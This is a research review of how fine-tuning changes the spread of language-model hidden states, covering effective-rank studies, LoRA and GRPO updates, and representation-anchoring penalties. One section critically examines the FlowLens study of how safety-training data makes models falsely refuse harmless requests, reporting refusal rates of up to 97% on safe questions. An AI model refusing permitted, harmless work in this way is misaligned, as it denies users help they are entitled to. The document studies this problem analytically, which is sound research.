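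Li and colleagues suggest that supervised fine-tuning spreads out the hidden states because the model memorises individual examples, and that this makes the model less robust on other kinds of prompt. To test this, they fine-tuned OLMo-2-1B checkpoints from different points in pretraining on Anthropic-HH, a set of conversations labelled with human preferences. The checkpoints with more pretraining ended with a lower loss on held-out Anthropic-HH conversations but a higher loss on AlpacaFarm, a different set of instructions. They also fine-tuned copies of the checkpoints on AlpacaFarm and had a language model compare the two versions. The win rate of the Anthropic-HH versions fell from 14% to 9% as pretraining lengthened and effective rank rose.

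This does not show that a rise in rank during fine-tuning reduces robustness. The experiment varied the length of pretraining, and the models with higher ranks had trained for longer. The win rate is also an indirect measure of robustness, since it depends on how good the AlpacaFarm versions were. Li and colleagues describe their findings as mainly correlational.

Their pretraining results are stronger evidence against treating a fall in rank as damage. In OLMo and Pythia models, effective rank dropped at the very start of pretraining, then rose, then fell again. The models became better at matching the frequencies of short word sequences while rank was rising, but most of their improvement on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, came during the later fall.

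Li and colleagues reproduced the rise and later fall in rank in a small linear model trained to sort inputs into classes. The rank fell when some classes were more common than others and the vectors had fewer dimensions than there were classes. Removing either condition prevented the fall. Language models meet both conditions, because some tokens are far more common than others and the vocabulary has far more tokens than the hidden state has dimensions, so a falling rank can be a normal part of learning.

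As rank fell during reinforcement learning, the Tülu model got better results from a few attempts at a problem but produced less variety across many. After 2,400 steps, it solved more problems from a mathematics competition than it had before reinforcement learning when given 16 attempts at each, but fewer when given 256.

### Changes in some layers and not others

Larger comparisons also show no general fall in spread. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* (Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2025) trained 1,070 models from 12 base models of about 7 billion parameters. It measured intrinsic dimension, an estimate of how many independent ways the vectors for sentences can vary. Fine-tuning barely changed intrinsic dimension in the lower half of the network. From about 60% of the way up, it rose sharply and stayed higher to the output. The correlation between the size of the weight changes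 and gains in accuracy was strongest at the same depth.

Harada and colleagues took these measurements on the fine-tuning data, where one would expect a model to learn new distinctions. The hidden states could still have become less varied on other texts, as they did on ordinary text in the model fine-tuned on time series.

*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared the published base and fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and of OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Effective rank changed across the layers in nearly the same way before and after fine-tuning. In OLMo2-13B it levelled off at about 0.05 in the middle layers and dropped below 0.01 near the output. Fine-tuning did not cause this drop, which Zhao and colleagues call a collapse, because the base model has it too.

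These values are not comparable with the much higher 0.74 that Liu, Chen and colleagues report for Qwen2.5-1.5B, because Zhao and colleagues averaged the hidden states within each text and used 1,000 texts per dataset. Those 1,000 averages can vary in at most 999 of OLMo2-13B's 5,120 directions.

The hidden states did drift near the output. In OLMo2-32B, CKA between the two versions stayed above 0.98 for most of the network and fell to about 0.94 in the last layer. The average hidden state moved by less than 1 unit in most layers, but by more than 12 in the last few. Fine-tuning clearly changed the model but had little visible effect on how many directions its hidden states used.

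The four studies measured different things:

| Study | Training | Hidden states measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | Successive stages, mostly LoRA | Every token of fixed prompts and answers | Effective rank fell |
| Li and colleagues | Tülu 3.1's supervised stage | Last token of each text, last layer | Effective rank rose |
| Harada and colleagues | Many separate fine-tuning runs | Sentence vectors from the training data | Intrinsic dimension rose in upper layers |
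| Zhao and colleagues | Published fine-tuned models | Average of each text's tokens | Effective rank changed little |

These differences could explain the disagreement. If fine-tuning makes the tokens within each answer more alike but moves the answers further apart, a measurement over all tokens could fall while one over whole texts rises. The training recipes could also have different effects. Telling the two explanations apart would require using the same measure and the same texts for all the models.

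### A failed prediction of compression

Gokul and Meher (2026), in *ORION*, tested whether added supervision would make hidden states more compact. Their models learned to predict where holes appear when someone folds a sheet of paper, punches it and unfolds it. Some models also learned to report the exact state of the paper after each fold. Gokul and Meher preregistered the prediction that this extra training would concentrate the hidden states in fewer directions.

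The extra training increased the spread of the last layer's hidden states instead of reducing it. The participation ratio was 10.4 without the training and 14.3 with it, and the number of directions needed for 90% of the variance rose from 19 to 26. Accuracy on familiar kinds of puzzle barely differed, at 97.5% and 98.0%.

TwoNN, a measure of intrinsic dimension based on each vector's two nearest neighbours, fell from 12.2 to 10.1. Intrinsic dimension and the spread of variance can therefore move in opposite directions, so the rise that Harada and colleagues found is compatible with a fall in effective rank.

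Gokul and Meher also removed directions from the last layer. Accuracy fell by 15 percentage points when they removed the eight directions with the most variance, compared with half a point when they removed eight random ones. When Li and colleagues removed the top ten directions from the language models they tested, accuracy on science questions hardly fell. The importance of high-variance directions evidently differs between models and tasks.

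The *ORION* models had about 11 million parameters and learned the puzzles from scratch, and the geometry results come from a single training run of each kind. These results provide little evidence about how fine-tuning affects a large language model, but they show that a plausible prediction of compression can be wrong.

### A narrow change can widen the spread

Fine-tuning can change hidden states mostly along one direction without collapsing them. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) subtracts the hidden states before fine-tuning from those afterwards and examines the spectrum of the differences. At layer 7, a single direction accounted for 79% of the variance in these differences for a language-inference task, 75% for training on software tool use and 68% for school mathematics. At layer 22, the shares were 33%, 18% and 17%. Safety training concentrated its changes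 in the shallower layers more than any other kind of task.

A change concentrated in one direction can raise or lower the effective rank of the hidden states, depending on the direction. The layer in the earlier example has variances of 4, 3, 2 and 1, and an effective rank of 3.60. If fine-tuning adds 3 units of variance to the largest direction, the effective rank falls to 3.18, but adding the same amount to the smallest raises it to 3.86.

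### The rank of the weights

In *GRRR*, Qi, Tang and Zhu compared weights before and after 29 training stages, such as fine-tuning a base model, in models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They computed the cosine similarity between each matrix's singular values before and after training, and it exceeded 0.9999 for every stage. This measure ignores uniform rescaling and depends mostly on the largest singular values, so it could miss changes among the smallest.

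Two weight matrices with the same spectrum can produce hidden states with different spreads. Suppose a layer's input has variance 4 along one direction and 1 along another. A matrix that doubles the input along only the first direction produces variances of 16 and 1, an effective rank of 1.25. A matrix that doubles it along only the second produces variances of 4 and 4, an effective rank of 2. Both matrices have singular values of 2 and 1.

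Qi, Tang and Zhu also tested whether the small changes in singular values mattered. They split each update into a part that rescales the original singular values and a remainder that changes how the matrix connects input and output directions. Then they added only the remainder to the original model. They looked at 25 training steps that had raised the average score on five mathematics tests by at least one point. In 24 of them, the model without the rescaling scored within 4.3 points of the fully trained one.

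The exception was a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters. Without the rescaling, its score dropped by 20.3 points. It got stuck reconsidering its answers and used the word "Wait" an average of 172 times per answer, up from 46. The singular values can therefore matter after unusually heavy training, but most of the gains in mathematics didn't depend on changing them. The tests did not cover refusals.

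### The rank of the update

A rank-16 LoRA update may put most of its strength into a few of its 16 directions, which gives it a low effective rank. *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tracked the effective rank of such updates in eight Llama and Qwen models learning mathematics. Under supervised fine-tuning, the trend in effective rank depended on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Effective rank fell at the lowest learning rate, 0.000005, and at the highest, 0.005. Between 0.00005 and 0.0005, it began to rise after about 25 steps. The models that benefited from fine-tuning did best in this range.

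With reinforcement learning, however, Liu, Wang and colleagues found that the update's effective rank fell at every learning rate they tested. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

They then changed supervised fine-tuning into GRPO one step at a time. The rank of the update still rose at middle learning rates when they replaced the reference solutions with the model's own correct answers, but the rise disappeared when they subtracted the group's average reward. The way a method turns rewards into training signals can therefore determine whether the rank rises or falls. A fall during GRPO does not necessarily mean that training is failing.

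Kazakov and Javat (2026), in *Structure Over Scale*, give direct evidence against a safe minimum rank. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on hard mathematics problems, varying the maximum rank of the LoRA update and the batch size:

| Maximum LoRA rank | Batch size | Effective rank of the update | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 64 | 4.7 | 78.1% |
| 8 | 128 | 4.2 | 64.0% |
| 8 | 256 | 4.0 | 20.3% |
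| 64 | 64 | 13.8 | 73.1% |
| 64 | 128 | 10.3 | 8.7% |
| 64 | 256 | 8.9 | 6.0% |
| 256 | 64 | 18.0 | 2.3% |

The run with a maximum rank of 256 failed even though its effective rank was the highest in the table. The best run had an effective rank of only 4.7. No cut-off in effective rank would separate the working runs from the failed ones.

With the maximum rank held at 8 or 64, larger batches lowered both effective rank and accuracy. But they also reduced the number of training steps from 674 to 168, so the lower rank may not have caused the lower accuracy. Kazakov and Javat conclude that effective rank helps describe an update but does not predict how well the model will perform. Their results concern only updates made by reinforcement learning without supervised fine-tuning, so they cannot show whether a fall in the rank of hidden states is harmful.

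### Whether a falling rank is a useful warning

The evidence does not support the claim that supervised fine-tuning generally lowers the rank of hidden states. The clearest fall comes from LoRA training in successive stages, and the Tülu results show that a standard supervised stage can raise the rank. Studies of weights and their updates cannot settle this, because neither determines the spectrum of the hidden states on its own. It is more defensible to claim that some training recipes concentrate the hidden states in fewer directions for some texts.

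A useful warning sign must distinguish harmful training from successful specialisation better than measurements that take less computation, such as loss on held-out text. Effective rank has not been shown to do this. It fell while pretrained models were gaining factual knowledge, and it rose in Wang's experiment when repeated training on eight examples damaged a small Qwen model. It followed later learning closely in the Qwen2.5-1.5B sequence, but output entropy did so just as well.

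A change in effective rank is more informative when compared with a healthy run. Liu, Chen and colleagues recommend comparing each specialised stage with general instruction training on the same number of tokens, because a fall in rank might come from extra training rather than the type of data. They also propose a control with adapters that should have no effect. If these adapters produced the same signal, the link between collapse and later learning would be less credible.

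An unusual rise or fall in effective rank is a reason to test the model further. Those tests have to measure the ability in question directly, for example by briefly training the checkpoint on a new task or checking its answers to harmful and harmless prompts.

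## Refusal training and false refusals: the FlowLens study

Liu, Zhou and colleagues argue that safety data repeats the same few phrases, and that training on it distorts a model's hidden states and so causes false refusals, in which the model turns down harmless requests. Researchers already knew that safety data could make models overcautious. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) mixed as many as 2,000 safety examples into 20,000 general ones. The model trained with all 2,000 responded overcautiously to more than half of 50 safe test prompts.

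### Stock phrases in safety data

Liu, Zhou and colleagues compared about 100,000 answers from each of three safety datasets with 100,000 general answers. They left out the prompts because fine-tuning computes its loss only on the answers. Token entropy measures how evenly a text uses different tokens, using the same formula that effective rank applies to directions.

| Answers | Token entropy | Distinct word pairs | Distinct word triples | Distinct tokens per 50-token segment |
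|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 9.18 | 4.8% | 40.8% | 67.2% |
| WildGuardMix | 11.11 | 15.2% | 54.1% | 63.7% |
| Tülu 3, safety part | 10.05 | 10.3% | 31.2% | 65.9% |
| General answers | 12.05 | 20.5% | 71.6% | 75.3% |

The paper's abstract contrasts an entropy of 9.18 with one of 12.05, and 4.8% distinct word pairs with 20.5%. Measured in bits, the two entropies correspond to about 580 and 4,200 equally common tokens. The lower figures, 9.18 and 4.8%, come from WildJailbreak alone, the most extreme of the three datasets on both measures. The introduction presents them as averages over all three, but the true averages are about 10.1 for entropy and 10.1% for word pairs.

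The three datasets also overlap. *Tulu 3* (2024), which documents the third, lists 110,983 safety prompts, of which 100,000 come from WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix.

The general answers include some Spanish ("sin embargo" and "por ejemplo" are among their most frequent phrases), and mixing languages raises entropy. The share of distinct word pairs also depends on the amount of text, since longer texts repeat more pairs, and the paper reports the number of answers but not their length. The last column largely avoids both problems because it counts distinct tokens within short segments. The gap is narrower in that column, but all three safety datasets still score below the general answers.

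"I'm sorry" occurs 5,062 times in the safety part of Tülu 3, or about once per twenty answers. Other refusals are worded differently, but much of this data probably doesn't consist of refusals. Although Liu, Zhou and colleagues call the answers "refusal-type completions", *Tulu 3* describes its safety prompts as covering both benign and harmful scenarios. A model trained on 40% safety data may therefore have seen far fewer than 40% refusals.

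Liu, Zhou and colleagues found that Tülu 3 models had lower average perplexity on safety answers than on general ones, although a minority of safety answers were very hard to predict. They interpret the low average as overconfidence in memorised refusals. But any competent model predicts repetitive text easily, so low perplexity doesn't show that these models have overfitted.

### How FlowLens works

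FlowLens uses principal component analysis to track hidden states across a model's layers. It runs a set of prompts through the model and keeps the hidden state of each prompt's last token at every layer. Llama-3.2-1B, the model in the main experiment, has 16 layers and hidden states of 2,048 numbers, so 1,000 prompts would give 16,000 vectors. FlowLens puts the vectors from all layers into one matrix, subtracts the average row and computes the principal components. Each prompt's hidden states then form a path through a single space, with one point per layer.

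Liu, Zhou and colleagues used TwoNN to estimate the intrinsic dimension of the vectors and decide how many components to keep. The estimate was 2.98, so they kept three. They then plotted the paths for questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. In all six chat models, the paths formed smooth curves ordered by layer.

One would expect such curves from the residual stream, since neighbouring points on a path differ by only one layer's output. The vectors also get much longer, from an average length of 9 at the first layer to 942 at the last. These figures are labelled as Llama-3.2-1B, but the last layer is numbered 31, so they may belong to a larger model. Variance grows with the square of length, so the late layers largely determine the components.

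To compare two models, FlowLens takes the third principal component of each, scaled to length 1, and computes

alignment score = |v₃(model) · v₃(reference)|

This is the cosine similarity of the two components, ignoring its sign.

An intrinsic dimension of 3 is a weak reason to use the third component. A TwoNN estimate can be low even when the variance is spread over many components. If three components were the right number to keep, it would be natural to compare the spaces that all three span. The paper doesn't explain why the score leaves out the first two or report how much variance the third accounts for.

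The paper also describes the data matrix in two incompatible ways. In the formal definition, each layer of each prompt has its own row, as the plots require. In the argument for the method's stability, all of a prompt's layers form one long row. For Llama-3.2-1B, a component would have 2,048 entries under the first description and 32,768 under the second. The long-row version gives each prompt a single position instead of a path, so results for one version do not necessarily hold for the other.

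### Varying the share of safety data

In the main experiment, Liu, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned copies of Llama-3.2-1B on 100,000 examples each from the Tülu 3 data. The share of safety examples ranged from 0 to 100% across the copies, in steps of ten percentage points, and the rest were random general examples. They used the model with no safety data as the reference for the alignment score, and measured false refusals on XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe questions.

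| Safety share of training data | Alignment score | False refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 63% |
| 10% | 0.94 | 74% |
| 20% | 0.91 | 79% |
| 30% | 0.89 | 81% |
| 40% | 0.85 | 84% |
| 50% | 0.82 | 86% |
| 60% | 0.84 | 82% |
| 70% | 0.83 | 81% |
| 80% | 0.77 | 85% |
| 90% | 0.76 | 92% |
| 100% | 0.75 | 97% |

The correlation between alignment and false refusals is −0.94. But the safety share drives both, so the correlation is weak evidence that one affects the other.

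Subtracting a linear effect of the safety share from both columns partly corrects for this and leaves a correlation of −0.73. But that result depends heavily on the model with no safety data, whose score is 1 because it is its own reference. Without that model, the correlation weakens to −0.51, which could easily arise by chance with ten points.

False refusals and alignment also don't change in proportion to each other. Between 70% and 80% safety data, false refusals rose by 4 points and alignment fell by 0.06. Between 80% and 100%, false refusals rose by 12 points, but alignment fell by only 0.02. Some of this may be noise. Liu, Zhou and colleagues state that they ran every experiment with three random seeds and that their tables show the variation, but this table has no error bars.

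A second experiment gives better evidence that safety data has a distinctive effect. Liu, Zhou and colleagues trained separate models on single domains and compared each with a shared set of components. The safety model scored 0.84, while the general models scored above 0.98, so fine-tuning does not always turn the third component this far. The safety-only model in the table scores lower, at 0.75, perhaps because it was compared with a different reference.

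Liu, Zhou and colleagues took these measurements at the last token, which was the last word of the question because they had removed final punctuation and left out the chat template, the standard markers that separate a user's message from the model's answer. In normal use, a chat model starts its answer after the closing markers, and the hidden state there bears more directly on whether it refuses.

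### What the false-refusal figures measure

*XSTest* contains 250 safe questions, such as how to kill weeds in a garden, that resemble unsafe ones, and 200 unsafe questions for contrast. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) labelled every response by hand as full compliance, partial refusal or full refusal. Liu, Zhou and colleagues define false refusal as "the precision of rejecting benign prompts", a phrase that could mean several things.

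The most natural reading is the percentage of safe questions that the model refuses, which would mean the model with no safety data refused 63% of them. Röttger and colleagues found that the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, which was known for overcaution, fully or partially refused about 60% of safe questions with its original system prompt. A Mistral model without a safety prompt did so for under 2%.

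A model can learn to refuse some requests without dedicated safety data, because general training data can also contain refusals. When the Tülu 3 team removed the safety datasets from an 8-billion-parameter model's training, its average on six safety tests fell from 93.1 to 74.7, so it evidently still refused many harmful requests. It seems less likely that a model could learn from general data alone to refuse most safe questions.

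At a 10% safety share, the 1-billion-parameter model refused 74% of safe questions, which is also surprising. About 12% of the full Tülu 3 data is safety data, and the 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on it answered or refused correctly on 90.4% of XSTest. Even if all its errors were false refusals, it refused only 17% of the safe questions. The 1-billion-parameter model's smaller size and shorter training could explain some of this difference, but so could different scoring.

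In statistics, "precision" would mean the percentage of refused questions that were safe. This reading doesn't fit the last row of the table. A model that refused all 250 safe questions would have 97% precision only if it refused at most about eight of the 200 unsafe ones, which is very unlikely after training on safety data alone.

The figures might also be overall accuracy. Liu, Zhou and colleagues say they followed the Tülu 3 evaluation protocol, which gives a single XSTest score for both complying with safe questions and refusing unsafe ones. A model that answered everything would score 56%, so 63% would be plausible without safety data, and the rise to 97% would be an improvement. But they clearly mean that the model got worse, since their abstract describes a rising rate of false refusals. A score of 97% would also be higher than the 93.3% that the finished 8-billion-parameter Tülu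 3 model got. None of the three readings fits well, and publishing how many safe and how many unsafe questions each model refused would settle the matter.

### A turning direction and a concentrated spectrum

According to the abstract, more safety data concentrates variance along a few components. The alignment score cannot be used to test this claim because it measures only how far one direction drifts.

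Liu, Zhou and colleagues write that variance along the third component grows steadily with the safety share, but the table they cite lists only alignment scores and false refusals. Their plots show the average position of the hidden states along a component at each layer, not the variance. Either effective rank or the share of variance in the top three components would have tested the claim directly.

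A score of 0.75 corresponds to a turn of 41 degrees. Whether that reflects a large change in the hidden states depends on the gaps between neighbouring eigenvalues. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, give a limit on how far a component can turn. For the third component it is

sin θ ≤ 2‖Σ′ − Σ‖ / min(λ₂ − λ₃, λ₃ − λ₄)

Here θ is the angle of the turn, Σ and Σ′ are the covariance matrices before and after the change, and the λs are the eigenvalues of Σ. ‖Σ′ − Σ‖ is the largest change in variance along any single direction. When the third eigenvalue is close to the second or fourth, the right-hand side is large, so the limit is of little use.

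If the third component holds 5% of the variance and the fourth holds 4.8%, a change in the covariance matrix worth only 0.1% of the total variance can turn the third component by 41 degrees. If the fourth held 1% instead, the same turn would require a change about twenty times as large. The paper reports no eigenvalues, so a score of 0.75 could reflect a slight change or a major one. Comparing the spaces spanned by the top three components would be more reliable, because the limit on how far a given change could turn that space would depend only on the gap between the third and fourth eigenvalues.

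Liu, Zhou and colleagues cite the wrong result for this kind of stability. They argue from Weyl's theorem that similar covariance matrices have similar leading eigenvectors, but the theorem only limits how much the eigenvalues can change. Bounding the change in the eigenvectors requires a gap between eigenvalues and a further result, such as the one above.

### The punctuation test

Liu, Zhou and colleagues present FlowLens as more stable than cosine similarity. To show this, they ran all 450 XSTest questions through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with and without the final question mark. With the question mark, the average cosine similarity between prompts fell from 1.0 in the first layer to 0.6 in the last. Without it, the average rose from 0.0 to 0.6. The correlation between the two versions' positions along the first FlowLens component was above 0.98.

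Cosine similarity starts out higher with question marks because every prompt then ends in the same token instead of a different word, so the hidden states are almost identical at first. As the layers add information from the rest of the question, the two versions converge on the same cosine similarity. The initial gap comes from a real difference in the last tokens, so the test doesn't show that cosine similarity is unreliable.

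The high correlation for FlowLens is fairly weak evidence of a close match. Since the first-layer states are nearly identical when every prompt ends in a question mark, there is almost no variation between prompts to correlate at that layer. The correlation is therefore probably between average curves across layers, and two curves that both rise steeply will correlate strongly even when they differ greatly. For example, if one grows a hundredfold over 32 layers and the other fortyfold, both at a steady percentage rate, their correlation is above 0.99.

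The test also did not check whether removing punctuation would change the components themselves, which the alignment score depends on, because Liu, Zhou and colleagues projected both versions onto the same components. They tested the first component, while the score uses the third. A more relevant check would be to retrain the model on another random sample of general data, without any safety examples, and measure how far the third component turns.

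### Repeated answers or missing contrasts

Even if safety data causes false refusals, the experiment doesn't show that repetition is the reason. Raising the share of safety data adds repetitive answers, but it also adds prompts with threatening words and removes general examples. Bianchi and colleagues suspected a shortage of harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones. Röttger and colleagues blame "lexical overfitting", in which a model becomes too sensitive to particular words in a prompt. In both explanations, false refusals result mainly from the training prompts, so training on varied refusals could cause them just as well as training on repetitive ones.

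An experiment could separate these explanations by training three models on the same number of safety examples. The first would use the original data. The second would use the same prompts with reworded refusals. The third would keep the original refusals but replace some of the other safety examples with harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. If repetition is the main cause, rewording the refusals should reduce false refusals. The Tülu 3 paper reports that adding contrasting prompts helped prevent false refusals, which supports the explanation based on prompts but doesn't rule out an effect of repetition.

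Liu, Zhou and colleagues doubt that more varied data would help much, because refusals have to be direct and unambiguous. They instead propose a penalty on the hidden states. They report stable benchmark scores with the penalty, but stable scores would be unsurprising even without it. When the Tülu 3 team left out the safety data, the 8-billion-parameter model's MMLU score went from 62.1 to 62.0, GSM8K from 76.2 to 76.9 and BBH from 67.9 to 68.3. Bianchi and colleagues saw changes of less than half a point on three question-answering tests after adding 2,000 safety examples.

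## Penalties that hold representations near the pretrained model

The earliest penalties against representation collapse limit how much fine-tuning changes a model, regardless of how the variance of its representations is spread. Researchers developed them between 2020 and 2023, mostly on text classifiers and image models far smaller than today's chat models. R3F and R4F limit the change indirectly, through the model's outputs, while REPINA and LDIFS compare hidden states with those of the pretrained model. Since 2025, several groups have tried hidden-state comparisons on language models that generate text.

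### R3F and R4F: penalising sensitivity to noise

Aghajanyan and colleagues divide a classifier into an encoder f, which turns a text into a hidden state, and a head g, which turns the hidden state into a probability for each class. They wanted to limit how far each training step shifts the distribution of hidden states, but they had no practical way to calculate that distribution. Their method R3F therefore works on the output. For each training text, it runs the token embeddings x through the model, adds a little random noise z to them and runs them through again. It then penalises the difference between the two sets of probabilities:

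loss = task loss + λ · KLₛ(g(f(x)), g(f(x + z)))

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. KLₛ is the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergence in both directions, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The noise has a scale of 0.00001.

An earlier method, SMART, searches for the small disturbance that changes the output most. Each step of that search needs an extra forward and backward pass through the network. Aghajanyan and colleagues calculate that R3F takes a third more computation than ordinary fine-tuning, while SMART takes at least twice as much as ordinary fine-tuning.

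R4F also divides each of the head's weight matrices by its largest singular value, so the head cannot magnify differences between hidden states. According to an appendix, small changes in the output then imply small changes in the hidden states. This doesn't follow, because a head that cannot magnify differences can still remove them. If the head is linear and chooses between two classes, its probabilities depend on only one direction in the hidden-state space, so the hidden states can change in any perpendicular direction without affecting the probabilities.

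R3F's formula also does not include the pretrained model. It compares the current model's outputs on clean and noisy versions of the same text. Suppose an encoder mapped every positive film review to one point and every negative review to another. It would have lost all other information about the reviews, yet noise would barely affect its output and the penalty would be close to zero. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether R3F prevents collapse in practice.

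Aghajanyan and colleagues fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa to classify film reviews, froze it, and trained a linear layer on its hidden states for each of six other tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. On every task, either R3F or R4F gave the best result and standard fine-tuning gave the worst. The researchers then fine-tuned on three more tasks in sequence and, after each one, tested how well a linear layer could still classify film reviews. Performance declined under standard fine-tuning and varied much less with their method. When they repeated a cycle of tasks three times, R4F again retained more than standard fine-tuning.

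"Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse" presents its probing results as plots without values, so the size of the benefit is hard to judge. It does give figures for a related test, XNLI, in which a model must judge whether one sentence follows from another. The test covers 15 languages, and the model had no fine-tuning data in most of them. Average accuracy rose from 80.9% with standard fine-tuning to 81.2% with R3F and 81.4% with R4F, although both methods lowered accuracy in Swahili by more than a point.

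### REPINA: forgiving changes that a simple map can undo

The most direct way to hold hidden states in place is to penalise their distance from the pretrained ones:

penalty = Σ ‖f_pre(x) − f_fin(x)‖²

The sum runs over the training texts, and f_pre and f_fin are the pretrained and fine-tuned encoders. Recent papers still use this plain form, often called anchoring. *When Synthetic Data Hurts* (2026) applies it to an encoder that retrieves skills for AI agents. *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* (2026) studies models that turn images and instructions into actions, and reports that anchoring alone beat five alternative settings on two benchmarks.

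Plain distance also penalises harmless changes, such as adding a constant to every hidden state. REPINA, the method of Razdaibiedina and colleagues, avoids this by first looking for a map φ that turns the new hidden states back into the old ones:

penalty = min over φ of Σ ‖f_pre(x) − φ(f_fin(x))‖²

Only the part of the change that φ cannot undo adds to the loss, so the strictness of the penalty depends on which maps are allowed. If φ must leave its input unchanged, REPINA reduces to plain anchoring. If φ can be a large neural network, it may reconstruct the old hidden states even after severe damage, so the penalty is weak.

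The table illustrates the difference using the earlier toy model, whose three numbers, each +1 or −1, stand for topic, language and harm. It gives the average penalty per prompt for four changes.

| Change to the hidden states | No map back | Best linear map | Best map of any kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 10 to the topic number | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Multiply the topic number by 10 | 81 | 0 | 0 |
| Replace language with topic × language | 2 | 1 | 0 |
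| Replace language with topic × harm | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Plain anchoring penalises the harmless shift 50 times as heavily as the complete loss of language in the last row. A linear map corrects this. In the third row, a neural network can still recover the language by multiplying two of the numbers together, but a linear map cannot.

With a linear map, REPINA's penalty would not stop fine-tuning from shrinking the gap between the hidden states of harmful and harmless prompts until it is too small for later layers to respond to, because the map could stretch the gap again. REPINA therefore protects the information in the hidden states, but not necessarily the model's behaviour.

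Razdaibiedina and colleagues tested two versions on BERT-large, a text encoder with 24 layers. REPINA-I uses no map and anchors the 5th, 10th or 20th layer, whichever works best on held-out data. REPINA-MLP uses a two-layer network as the map and acts on the last layer. The researchers compared both versions with standard fine-tuning and four other methods on 13 classification tasks, and one or the other version came first on 10.

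The next table shows each method's average score over the 13 tasks and the results of a probing experiment like that of Aghajanyan and colleagues. In this experiment, Razdaibiedina and colleagues fine-tuned on one of eight tasks and then trained a linear layer for each of the 12 others. The last two columns show diversity, measured as the geometric mean of the 5 or 20 largest eigenvalues computed from the dot products between hidden states.

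| Method | Fine-tuning tasks | Probes on other tasks | Diversity, top 5 | Diversity, top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 81.2 | 39.4 | 396 | 14 |
| R3F | 82.5 | 38.5 | 397 | 13 |
| Noisy copies of the training data | 83.7 | 41.7 | 481 | 18 |
| Penalty on weight changes | 83.6 | 43.2 | 484 | 20 |
| Top layers reset before training | 83.3 | 44.0 | 425 | 13 |
| REPINA-I | 84.0 | 48.1 | 584 | 22 |
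| REPINA-MLP | 84.4 | 47.1 | 463 | 13 |

Much of REPINA's lead on the fine-tuning tasks comes from one dataset, SciTail, where REPINA-MLP scored 94.8 and standard fine-tuning scored 71.6. Without SciTail, REPINA-MLP's average lead over standard fine-tuning shrinks from 3.2 points to 1.5. Its average lead over the penalty on weight changes is 0.8 points across all 13 tasks. The averages exclude failed runs, in which a model did little better than always guessing the most common class.

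The probing results are stronger evidence of preservation, because both versions of REPINA beat standard fine-tuning by about eight points. R3F did slightly worse than standard fine-tuning, which contradicts the original finding. The second study used a different encoder, different tasks and one fixed learning rate, so R3F's benefit may depend on the set-up.

Probe scores don't measure only what survives from pretraining, however. Resetting the top layers to random weights destroys the pretrained information in those layers, yet it raised the average probe score by almost five points. The table of probe scores also has no entry for BERT-large before fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how much of the original information REPINA kept.

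REPINA-MLP had no more diversity than standard fine-tuning among the top 20 eigenvalues, but its probe score was 7.7 points higher. This fits the toy example, where a map back can undo a severe concentration of variance. It also casts doubt on whether diversity is what makes hidden states useful for other tasks. Another weakness of the diversity measure is that doubling the length of every hidden state quadruples it. Some of REPINA-I's advantage could therefore come from keeping the vectors long, which would not affect effective rank.

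### LDIFS: matching several layers of an image model

Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, studied CLIP, a model from OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions. They fine-tuned its image encoder on one classification task at a time and tested how well linear probes could do the others. Their measure of "concept forgetting" is

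Δ = probe accuracy after fine-tuning − probe accuracy before

A negative Δ means the encoder has become less useful for a task outside its fine-tuning data. The probe was refitted after fine-tuning, so a shift or rotation of the features does not count as forgetting. Unlike the probe scores for REPINA, Δ includes the pretrained model's score.

Mukhoti and colleagues proposed LDIFS, a penalty that joins the features from several layers into one long vector and penalises its average squared distance from the same vector in the pretrained model. They compared it with L2SP, an older penalty on the distance between the pretrained and fine-tuned weights. Two networks with very different weights can compute nearly the same features, so they expected a penalty on features to restrict learning less.

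The table shows the average Δ over the other datasets. In all three columns, fine-tuning started from a head already trained on the task with the encoder frozen.

| Fine-tuning task | No penalty | Weight penalty (L2SP) | Feature penalty (LDIFS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | −8.73 | −2.11 | −0.29 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | −6.02 | +1.49 | +2.64 |
| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | −3.75 | −0.85 | +1.32 |
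| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | −0.94 | +1.18 | +1.27 |
| Car models (Stanford Cars) | −0.63 | +0.47 | −0.18 |
| Average over all ten tasks | −2.59 | +0.29 | +0.86 |

The weight penalty alone provides most of the protection. But it lowered average accuracy on the fine-tuning tasks from 91.6% to 90.7%, while accuracy with LDIFS, the feature penalty, was 91.7%. The gap was wider on traffic signs, at 95.0% for the weight penalty and 97.8% for LDIFS. The main advantage of LDIFS over the weight penalty is therefore that it interferes less with learning.

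LDIFS used only images from the fine-tuning task, yet it also kept features close to their pretrained values on other datasets. Matching only the last layer worked much worse in a test on satellite images. Razdaibiedina and colleagues similarly found that anchoring an intermediate layer of BERT worked better than anchoring the top one. A penalty on the last layer alone lets earlier layers change, as long as later layers compensate on the training examples.

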